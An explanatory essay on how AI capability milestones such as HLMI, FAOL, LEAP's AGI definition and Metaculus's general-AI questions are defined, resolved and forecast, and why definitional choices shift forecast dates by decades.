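# Choosing capability milestones for AI forecasts

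## What is a capability milestone, and what makes one worth forecasting?

A capability milestone is a stated level of AI ability, or a stated effect of AI on the world, whose arrival date people try to forecast. Examples are "AI that can do any office job" and "AI that doubles the rate of economic growth". Governments, companies and researchers use these forecasts to judge how long they have to prepare and what to work on in the meantime. The forecasts differ by decades, partly because people disagree about the technology. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, found that they also differ because people use similar names for different events.

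### Turning a vague event into a date

An operationalisation is a rewording of a milestone that lets observers check whether AI has reached it. For example, "seriously good at mathematics" is too vague to check. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of prediction) when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the best school-age mathematicians.

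A forecaster answers such a question with a timeline, which is a probability distribution over the date of the event. A hypothetical participant might have given a 10% chance of a gold medal by the end of 2025, 50% by the end of 2030 and 90% by the end of 2045. If F(t) is the probability that the event happens by date t, the median is the date at which F(t) = 1/2, here the end of 2030. If the forecaster thinks the event may never happen, F levels off below 1, and if it levels off below 1/2, the forecast has no median.

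Resolution is the procedure that decides whether and when the event happened. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, so the Forecasting Research Institute could score its forecasters. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the institute's superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% probability and its experts 8.6%.

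A median alone doesn't tell readers how uncertain a forecaster is. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes his whole distribution for AI that can match or beat the best human experts at almost any cognitive task. In the version discussed in Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the most likely year (the mode) was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the middle 80% of the distribution ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Most people who hear only that the median is four years away will picture three to five years, a much narrower range than Kokotajlo's.

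Newspapers have made this mistake too. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had compared its old mode with its new medians. The old mode was earlier than the old median, so the comparison exaggerated how much later the group's forecasts had become. The group conceded that it had not made the right numbers easy to find.

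Problems can also arise when a forecast question is resolved. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* points out that "Will Waymo expand to London?" could refer to a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, which are months apart. Even exact rules can produce the wrong answer. In *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, Juan Gil describes a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did, but the market resolved to "no" because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which would not comment.

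One remedy is to leave the wording loose and appoint a judge. In an extreme case, the 2022 tournament included a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The answer should be easy to check, but forecasters are strictly predicting what Bostrom will say, not whether artificial general intelligence will exist.

When a term is as contested as "general intelligence", the answer can depend on who judges and which test they use. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests the claim that current systems already count as general intelligence because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the five families of definition it considers, only the one based on task performance supported the claim. Three others did not, and the economic one was inconclusive without evidence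 about replaced workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts deserve little weight. Even so, the paper raises a practical question about who gets to certify that general intelligence has arrived and who may change the threshold afterwards.

### Capability, deployment and impact

A precise forecasting question can still be about the wrong stage. Sarma and colleagues separate what AI can do (capability), what people use it for (deployment) and what changes as a result (impact). A capability exists once one system has it, even if that system is used only inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people build the capability into widely used products and workflows. Impact begins when productivity, employment or the balance of power between countries measurably changes.

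Imagine a system that can do everything a company's tax accountant does. In March 2028 its developer tests it on the complete files of two hundred firms, and its returns are better and cheaper than those of experienced accountants. The developer then spends a year on security and on finding an insurer willing to cover mistakes. Tax authorities take two more years to accept returns without a human signature. By 2032 half of all mid-sized companies use the system. Most of them move their accountants to disputes and advice, and stop replacing the ones who retire. Employment in the profession falls to half its old level in 2041.

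In this story, you could defend 2028, 2032 or 2041 as the year AI replaced accountants, depending on what counts as replacement. Two forecasters whose medians are thirteen years apart might therefore agree about every event in the story.

Public disagreements over AI timelines may have a similar cause. Sarma and colleagues note that computer scientists usually forecast capability while economists usually forecast impact, so a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right.

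It is uncertain how long the gaps will be. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. ChatGPT, by contrast, had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues cite the ChatGPT figure as a reason not to rely too heavily on the electrification one, which is fair, but the two measure different gaps. The ChatGPT figure measures how fast people can take up an existing capability, while the electrification figure measures how long an economy takes to get much out of a technology it already uses. Quick sign-ups are weak evidence about the length of that second gap. A sufficiently capable AI might shorten both gaps by helping with its own rollout.

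### The proposed targets

Forecasters have proposed a good many milestones. Most concern capability, though several mix the stages.

- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human breadth and level of ability, and it has no agreed definition.
- Human-level AI, in the glossary of the introductory site AISafety.info, can solve most of the cognitive problems an average human can solve.
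- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, in the wording of Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), who surveyed AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.
- Full automation of labour (FAOL), from the same survey, is the point at which people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.
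- Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which makes it the target of the Kokotajlo forecast above.
- Superintelligence, in Bostrom's definition, greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.
- A time horizon is the length of task, in human expert working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability such as 50%.
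- The Automated Coder (AC), a milestone of the AI Futures Project, arrives when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives, roughly, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
- PASTA, the writer Holden Karnofsky's "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", is AI that can automate human research and development.
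- Transformative AI (TAI), also Karnofsky's term, brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.
- APS-AI, from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, outperforms humans at important tasks, makes plans in pursuit of goals and understands its strategic position with respect to people.
- A self-sufficient AI population, proposed by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, could go on maintaining and copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.
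- The point of no return is the day on which people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly.

### What a forecaster has to assume

A forecast needs more than a named target. In *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, Zach Stein-Perlman says that anyone running a survey should specify whether the forecast assumes that no catastrophe comes first, whether it assumes that nobody slows AI down out of concern for safety, and whether it is about when the event happens or when it becomes feasible. He also wants to know whether respondents are giving their own impression or a view that defers partly to other people's, since forecasters who all defer to one another provide less information than their number suggests.

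Some surveys define feasibility surprisingly broadly. For individual tasks, Grace and colleagues told respondents to call a task feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could implement it in less than a year, whether or not any lab would choose to. By that definition, the imaginary tax system became feasible in 2027, before anyone had built it, which adds a fourth date to the accountants' example.

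The instruction for HLMI and FAOL was "Think feasibility, not adoption". People find this distinction hard to keep in mind. Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents read FAOL as requiring adoption anyway. Sarma and colleagues carefully distinguish capability from deployment, but even they describe FAOL as requiring both capability and economic deployment.

Such surveys have long included assumptions about catastrophe. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) reproduces a question from a 2011 conference survey that opens "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption", but only for HLMI, not for FAOL. A respondent who worried about a world war therefore had a reason unrelated to machines to give FAOL a later date.

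Even experienced forecasters can easily leave a condition unsettled. In the AI Futures Project's timelines update of 16 August 2026, Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead admitted that they had never been clear about whether their forecasts accounted for deliberate slowdowns. Their supplementary notes implied that they did, but in practice the forecasters had not thought about it much, and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. They decided that from then on their dates would be conditional on progress going "as fast as is technically feasible", with no government intervening to slow it, for example. They think this is more informative than a forecast that includes guesses about how much the world will slow progress.

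Some simple arithmetic shows how much the condition can matter. Say a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 if nobody slows down. Say the same person sees a 40% chance of a serious slowdown, in which case the chance of arrival by that date drops to 10%. The overall probability is then

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40.

The conditional median falls before the end of 2030 and the unconditional median falls after it, even though both reflect the same beliefs. A slowdown is a realistic possibility. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project itself proposes delaying superintelligence to 2040. That same month, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, according to the think tank IFP.

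A conditional forecast may never be tested. If governments slow AI down, for example, nobody will be able to say whether the dates forecast for a world without a slowdown were right. "Feasible" also has two uses in these forecasts. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, a milestone can be feasible before anyone has built the system. The AI Futures Project forecasts when real systems would appear if nobody held them back.

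### What makes a good target

Stein-Perlman suggests that a good target should be useful, or track something we care about, and should be easy to forecast. Maybe, Stein-Perlman adds, it should also be simple or concrete, and depend only on the AI rather than on other facts about the world. Each criterion is sensible, but it is hard to meet all of them at once.

The more concrete a forecasting question is, the less relevant it tends to be. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, looked at the opening questions of an AI tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions were about how many papers on language processing would appear on a preprint server by 2030, and how much graphics performance a dollar would buy on given dates. Anyone can settle such questions with a search and a calculator, but Sempere could not see how they related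 to any impending decision.

A proxy milestone is an event that is easy to check and stands in for the one that matters. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) try to find the most useful questions about such events by asking how much each answer would tell us about the outcome of interest. A question whose answer would move someone's estimate of disaster from 10% to 40% is worth asking even if its wording is somewhat untidy, but one that would move it only to 11% has little value however cleanly it resolves. Ord goes further and forecasts a deliberately vague threshold, arguing that no precise one serves the same purpose.

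Each forecasting method suits particular milestones, so a forecaster who already has a method will be tempted to choose whichever milestone it predicts most easily, whether or not anybody needs to know when that milestone will be reached. For example, comparing the computing power of machines with that of the brain bears most directly on when AI might have humanlike abilities, while models of economic growth produce forecasts of economic variables.

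Another proposed criterion is that a target should depend on the AI alone. TAI fails this test, as Stein-Perlman shows with an example. Suppose the AI of 2025 would need ten years to bring about a new industrial revolution, while the AI of 2026 would need only one. The later system sets off the change, so whether the earlier one was transformative depends on what else was going on in the world. Stein-Perlman finds this odd in a definition of a kind of AI.

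Cotra, by contrast, defends a milestone that depends on deployment. A self-sufficient AI population needs robots, power stations and chip factories as well as clever software, so its date depends on how widely people have deployed AI, which she calls "a feature rather than a bug". She expects companies to automate AI production as soon as AI can handle it. Anyone who expects a long delay disagrees with her about the future, and a pure capability milestone would conceal that disagreement.

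Whether a milestone should include factories depends on what the forecast is for. A laboratory deciding when to start testing for dangerous abilities wants a milestone that ignores factories, since a dangerous ability can do harm long before it is widely deployed. Someone asking whether AI could survive without us needs a milestone that includes them, because AI's survival would depend on factories as much as on its abilities. Leaving them out would make the forecast simpler, but it would no longer answer that question.

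Even a concrete and relevant target can be impossible to observe. In a later piece for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes the first moment when AI systems could keep AI research going without any humans, however slowly and wastefully. Nobody would hand a research programme over to systems that could barely run it, so the moment would probably pass unnoticed. Cotra says she would not be totally shocked to learn that it had already passed.

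## How much does the forecast date depend on the definition?

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading AI venues, in what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. Of these, 1,714 forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 forecast full automation of labour (FAOL). The forecasts were 69 years apart, although the two milestones sound almost identical.

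### Every task or every occupation

HLMI requires machines to do "every task" better and more cheaply than human workers. FAOL applies the same standard to every occupation, and is met once people could build such machines. Both definitions exclude anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, then averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50% probability in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for FAOL.

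This is odd, because an occupation looks like a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better than we can, they can do everything a surgeon does, and so they can do surgery. The definition of FAOL even calls an occupation "the task". On this reading FAOL should come no later than HLMI, so for any date t

P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t).

The averages broke that rule by a wide margin in 2023 and in earlier surveys. The gap was 75 years in the 2016 survey and 104 years in the 2022 survey.

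Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. If the two phrases describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that people answer differently depending on the question's wording. But respondents may not think of occupations as bundles of tasks. They might picture a "task" as a short, separate chore, and believe that machines will soon write every memo a manager writes while doubting that machines could do the manager's job for a year.

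The order of the questions could also explain at least part of the gap. Before respondents reached the FAOL question, they had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, and estimate a date for that too. Having just considered an occupation that is hard to automate, they may have given later dates for FAOL. This explanation is plausible, but it is a guess.

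The assumption of no major disruption, which applied only to HLMI, probably explains little of the gap. Respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so a rough straight-line estimate for 2037 is about 30%. They gave FAOL only a 10% chance by 2037. For disruption to explain that difference, they would have had to expect wars and other disasters to prevent FAOL in two-thirds of the cases where it would otherwise have arrived by then.

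The gap also depends on the probability level. At the 10% level it is only ten years (2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL). Counting from 2023, the forecast wait for FAOL was about three and a half times as long as the wait for HLMI at the 10% level, and nearly four times as long at the 50% level, so the change of wording seems to have stretched the whole distribution.

Some of that may be because people answer very hard questions inconsistently. Grace and colleagues gave half their respondents fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked for the years. They gave the other half fixed years and asked for the probabilities. Both groups saw the same definition of HLMI, but the 50% point was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second.

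There is some reason to think the HLMI answer better reflects what these researchers believed. They also estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median time left to reach human level would be 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This calculation is crude because it covers one area at a time and ignores any acceleration.

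HLMI also has different definitions in different surveys, so it helps to check which one a source is using. In Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey, HLMI meant a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Sarma and colleagues use that definition when reporting the 2023 results, which makes 2047 look like the date for a much weaker machine than the one respondents had in mind.

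All these answers are now three years old, but in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. The HLMI date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then came forward by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023. Quoting 2047 as AI researchers' current view assumes that their views haven't changed since that jump.

### Asking the same people about different events

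Asking the same people about several definitions is a more direct test of their effect. The Forecasting Research Institute did this during and after its 2022 tournament, and Hadshar compared the answers in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

During the tournament, superforecasters gave a median date of 2060 for "advanced AI". This meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges (a conversation in which it has to convince them it is human), answer questions well in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. In a survey afterwards, superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at only 13%, where AGI meant cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. They gave a 3.8% chance of transformative AI by 2070, meaning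 a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 15%.

These differences make sense, unlike the gap between HLMI and FAOL. A machine could pass all four tests and still be bad at plumbing, and an economy could automate a great deal of work without growing by 15% in a year. If a headline called all three events "AGI", a consistent forecaster would appear to have given contradictory dates.

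Some of the forecasts were inconsistent, though. The superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance of growth above 15% by 2070 but only a 3% chance by 2100. No one person could consistently hold both views, since the later deadline includes the earlier one. The gap was larger for the tournament's experts, who gave 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. Hadshar notes that the later survey offered no rewards for accuracy and no discussion with teammates. OpenAI also released ChatGPT while that survey was under way, which probably made the forecasts less consistent.

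### A definition with numbers in it

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers. It also surveys superforecasters and the public. The eighth wave, held between 20 April and 11 May 2026, included a question about AGI with a much more exact definition than HLMI. The results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). To count, a commercially available AI system has to meet two conditions:

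- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

If a translator's job consists of twenty such tasks, the system must beat a translator in the top tenth of the profession at eighteen of them. It can fail at the other two, even if clients care about those most. But it must reach the same standard in every other desk job, so one difficult profession could delay the date by years.

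The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of LEAP panellists will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

It would be easy to report this as "experts expect AGI by 2050", but that leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. If G(t) is the probability of arrival by date t given that arrival comes before 2100, the overall probability is

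F(t) = 0.8 × G(t).

For F to reach 50%, G has to reach 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. G is 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so linear interpolation puts the overall median at about 2057. This calculation treats several group medians as one person's distribution, but the expert with the median view on whether AGI will arrive may be far from the median on when. Still, the correction is about seven years, more than twice the difference between experts and superforecasters.

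LEAP's AGI is easier to reach than HLMI in two ways. It excludes physical work, and it can cost up to five times as much as a person, whereas HLMI must be cheaper than a person. Yet even the conditional date is later than 2047, the date AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2023. LEAP also requires a commercial product and a majority vote, which may explain some of the difference. Its panel also has a different mix of people from a survey of AI researchers, and the choice of respondents can affect the forecast as much as the definition does.

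Even this careful definition comes in two versions. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's post describes the event as the first year in which a commercial system beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This version requires better performance, but it has no cost limit and doesn't require success in every occupation. A reader who copied the footnote's definition would therefore attach the 2050 date to a different event.

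### Forecasting a vote

LEAP's AGI question resolves by panel vote, so it shares the weakness of the question about Bostrom. Panellists may expect the vote to come after the event or before it. If a system seems to outdo most barristers in 2045, the panel will have to judge from memory whether the system meets the 90th-percentile condition, unless somebody recorded how well barristers performed in 2025. By the 2090s, most voters will be people who haven't joined the panel yet.

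A forecast of how a panel will vote can be mistaken for a probability. An earlier LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would pick each as the best match. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, points out that the institute's report first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

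Even a forecast of which option will win the vote would not give the probability of rapid progress. In titotal's example, someone thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. This person expects the panel to choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress really is rapid, and 20% of the time if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36.

The person would honestly answer 36% while believing 23%. The real question was even further from asking for the person's own probability, because it asked for a share of votes. If you think 30% of the panel will choose an option, you answer 30% whether you are 51% or 99% sure. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, admitted misreading the question.

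The institute corrected its report but defended its method, with some justification. Researchers can count votes even if people in 2030 disagree about whether progress was rapid, so asking about the vote lets them find out who forecasts well. Ezra Karger of the institute added that a panellist who will call any future "rapid" can still usefully predict what the others will say. In response, titotal proposed asking panellists for both their own probability and a forecast of the vote. This would require one more question and would separate doubts about AI from doubts about the panel.

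The AGI question in Wave 8 avoids part of this problem because respondents estimate the probability of a majority rather than a share of votes.

### Metaculus and its two kinds of general AI

The forecasting site Metaculus relies more on specific tests. In the easier of its two best-known questions, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, requires a single system to do four things:

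- pass a fairly undemanding Turing test, of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize
- score at least 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to (the Winograd Schema Challenge)
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data
- explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

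The harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try their best to identify the machine. The system must also assemble a complicated model car, answer questions across many fields and write good code.

The medians below come from Sarma and colleagues for 2020, from Hadshar for 2022, and from copies of the Metaculus pages for later dates.

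| Date of forecast | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | about 2070 |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Early 2025 | 2026 | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| After 10 November 2026 | – | April 2030 |

The choice between these questions changed the forecast date by twelve years in 2022, but by only about three by the second half of 2026. The median date for the harder question has come forward by about forty years since 2020, although it receded by three years during 2025. Some of this change may reflect new forecasters joining, but forecasters changing their minds has clearly mattered more here than the choice of question.

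In the second half of 2026, the middle 50% of Metaculus forecasts still spanned more than eight years for general AI (March 2028 to October 2036) and more than three years for the weak version (September 2026 to November 2029).

Both questions were still open in the second half of 2026, which is surprising for the weak one. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported in February that the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the weak question's four tests as passed, leaving only the Atari game. He credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the pronoun puzzles to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4, but the rules require one system to pass all four. Outsiders also can't easily check how many SAT papers a company used in training.

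The remaining forecast is therefore partly about whether anyone will bother to test one system on an old video game and publish the result. In early 2025 the median was 2026. It has since moved to 2027, even though the date for the harder question has returned to where it was. The tests were a reasonable proxy for general ability in 2020 but are now a poor one, because a company has little to gain from passing the last of them.

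Metaculus resolves its question about weakly general AI through a demonstration or a credible statement by the developers. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts whom the author chooses decide by majority vote. The official date is then the day someone first publicly described the system, so the judges could decide in 2028 that weakly general AI had arrived in 2026.

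Sarma and colleagues suspect that questions like these produce earlier dates than surveys do, because their writers have to narrow "AGI" to a few checkable feats, which are easier to achieve than general competence. The Turing tests and exam scores likely do make the date earlier, but the model car may make it later, since a system that could do all office work might still be unable to build one.

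### What remains when the wording is fixed

Some disputes about AGI are almost entirely about what the term means. On 6 September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that "AGI has arrived", referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Huang and Marcus could agree about everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

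Differences in definition can affect decisions. Sarma and colleagues cite 2024 war games in which players recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

But forecasters still disagree a lot when they share a definition. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) split the variation in LEAP's expert forecasts into the uncertainty within each person's forecast and the disagreement between people. Across all the questions, each made up roughly half of the total.

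Suppose two forecasters give average dates of 2040 and 2060 for the same milestone, each with a standard deviation of ten years. The variance within each forecast is 10² = 100. The variance between the forecasts is also 100, because each average is ten years from their common mean of 2050. If the two came to agree on a central date, the total variance would fall by half, from 200 to the 100 that comes from each forecaster's own stated uncertainty.

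Panellists may disagree partly because they read the same words differently, as happened with the question about rapid progress. That probably isn't the main cause, since most LEAP questions concern specific benchmarks or events and leave less room for misreading. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

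People who expect HLMI at different times don't necessarily disagree about what AI will do next year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares survey respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups predicted AI's 2025 benchmark scores about equally well, and the slight edge of those with later dates was not statistically significant.

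Epoch AI suggests that forecasters can expect similar benchmark scores and still disagree about how much progress towards HLMI those scores indicate. Its example is the disagreement between Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. Giving both men the same definition wouldn't settle their disagreement, and new benchmark results might not settle it for some years either.

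## What does human-level AI mean, and how would we know it had arrived?

Most definitions of AGI use an old standard, the human mind. A tester compares a machine's ability to perceive, remember, learn and reason with people's, and ignores whether anyone would pay for the result. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, people who had seen the same test results disagreed about whether the model met this standard.

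### Why compare machines with people?

The best reason to use humans as the benchmark is that they are the only known example of the broad competence that forecasters are trying to predict in AI. One ordinary person can learn to drive, keep accounts, speak Portuguese and notice that a friend is upset. This shows that broad competence is possible, and psychologists have spent more than a century working out how to test for it.

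The comparison also solves a technical problem. In the late 2000s Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is how well agent π does in environment μ, and the sum runs over all computable environments. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simpler environments count for more. But a program's length depends on the machine that runs it, so somebody has to choose a "reference machine", and a different choice can rank the same agents differently. According to *agi (disambiguation)*, jasmi.news' history of the term "AGI", Legg later came to favor human-level benchmarks because people are the most natural reference machine. Using people as the reference is still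 a choice, but everybody already knows roughly what "human-level" means.

A cognitive target also doesn't depend on markets or law. In the accountants' story, the AI tax system matched experienced professionals in March 2028, and no insurer or tax authority could change that date. Testers can examine a new model the week it comes out. A machine that can learn whatever a person can learn will also be able to do jobs that don't exist yet, which a list of today's occupations can't cover.

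Some psychologists reject the idea of general intelligence. Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that it doesn't exist in machines or in people. In her view, different abilities can interfere with each other. Young children's flexible minds help them learn fast but also make them poor long-term planners. Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, objects for a different reason, calling the human level "an arbitrary point" in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

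Gopnik's objection is a good reason not to reduce a mind to one number, but testers can still compare machines with people one ability at a time. Goertzel's is harder to answer, since nothing special has to happen on the day a machine draws level with us. (Others argue that human minds are too specialised to be a good yardstick for paid work.)

### Passing for human

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950, with conversations in text only. The score is how often judges take the machine for a human.

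Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, had each judge talk for five minutes with either a person or a machine. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time. They took ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, for a human 22% of the time, and real humans 67%. Whether GPT-4 passed depends on the pass mark, because judges did about as well as chance at identifying it but took real people for human noticeably more often.

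In a stricter version of the test, the judge has to choose between a person and a machine. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had each judge talk to both at the same time for five minutes and then say which was the person. If judges can't tell the two apart, they should pick the machine half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona. They picked Llama 3.1, with the same instructions, 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from half. They picked ELIZA 23% of the time and GPT-4o 21%.

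ELIZA's score is hard to explain if the test measures intelligence. ELIZA mostly turns the user's statements back into questions, yet it did about as well as GPT-4o, which can write working software. Jones and Bergen had already found in their 2024 experiment that style and social or emotional cues mattered more than traditional signs of intelligence.

A longer test might be more informative. Five minutes split between two conversations leaves a judge little time to probe. With two hours, as in the harder Metaculus question, a judge could teach the machine a new card game and check whether it still knew the rules at the end. Forecasts of when a machine will pass "the Turing test" could therefore differ by years if they don't specify the length of the conversation and the skill of the judges, because they may refer to different tests.

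### Scoring a mind part by part

Newer definitions divide the mind into abilities and score each one. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "levels of AGI", which rate how well a system performs separately from how many kinds of task it can do. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. An "Emerging" AGI is about as good as an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues classed the ChatGPT of the time as Emerging. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, explains in its briefing *AGI* that such models were still below the median skilled person in most domains.

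The levels are a useful vocabulary, but they aren't a test. As Scientific American points out, the proposal left open which tasks to use, how many make a system general, and how to measure the human baseline.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) fills in many of these details. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists built by analysing which test results tend to go together. The list has ten domains, each worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

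| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Many of the memory tests, such as recalling a grocery list from earlier in the day, are easy for people. Developers can partly work around the weakness by giving a model very long transcripts to reread. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated context.

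*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the scores lets excellence in one domain hide a complete lack of ability in another. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system could score 90 while having no long-term memory, so they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

A different kind of average wouldn't necessarily help. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. GPT-5 would score 0 out of 100 because it gets 0 for memory storage. If that score rose to 1 point out of 10, GPT-5's ordinary total would rise from 57 to 58, and its geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 49. One point seems too small a gain for a system that has just begun to form memories, but 49 points seems far too large.

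The grading is also less mechanical than the table suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and let anyone grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train a model for one fixed test. But two graders may reach different totals, so a forecasting question that used the score would have to name the grader.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a newer proposal from Google DeepMind, drops the total score and lists ten "faculties": perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Testers would give the same unpublished tasks to the AI and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education.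 The system's score on each faculty is the percentage of those adults it beats.

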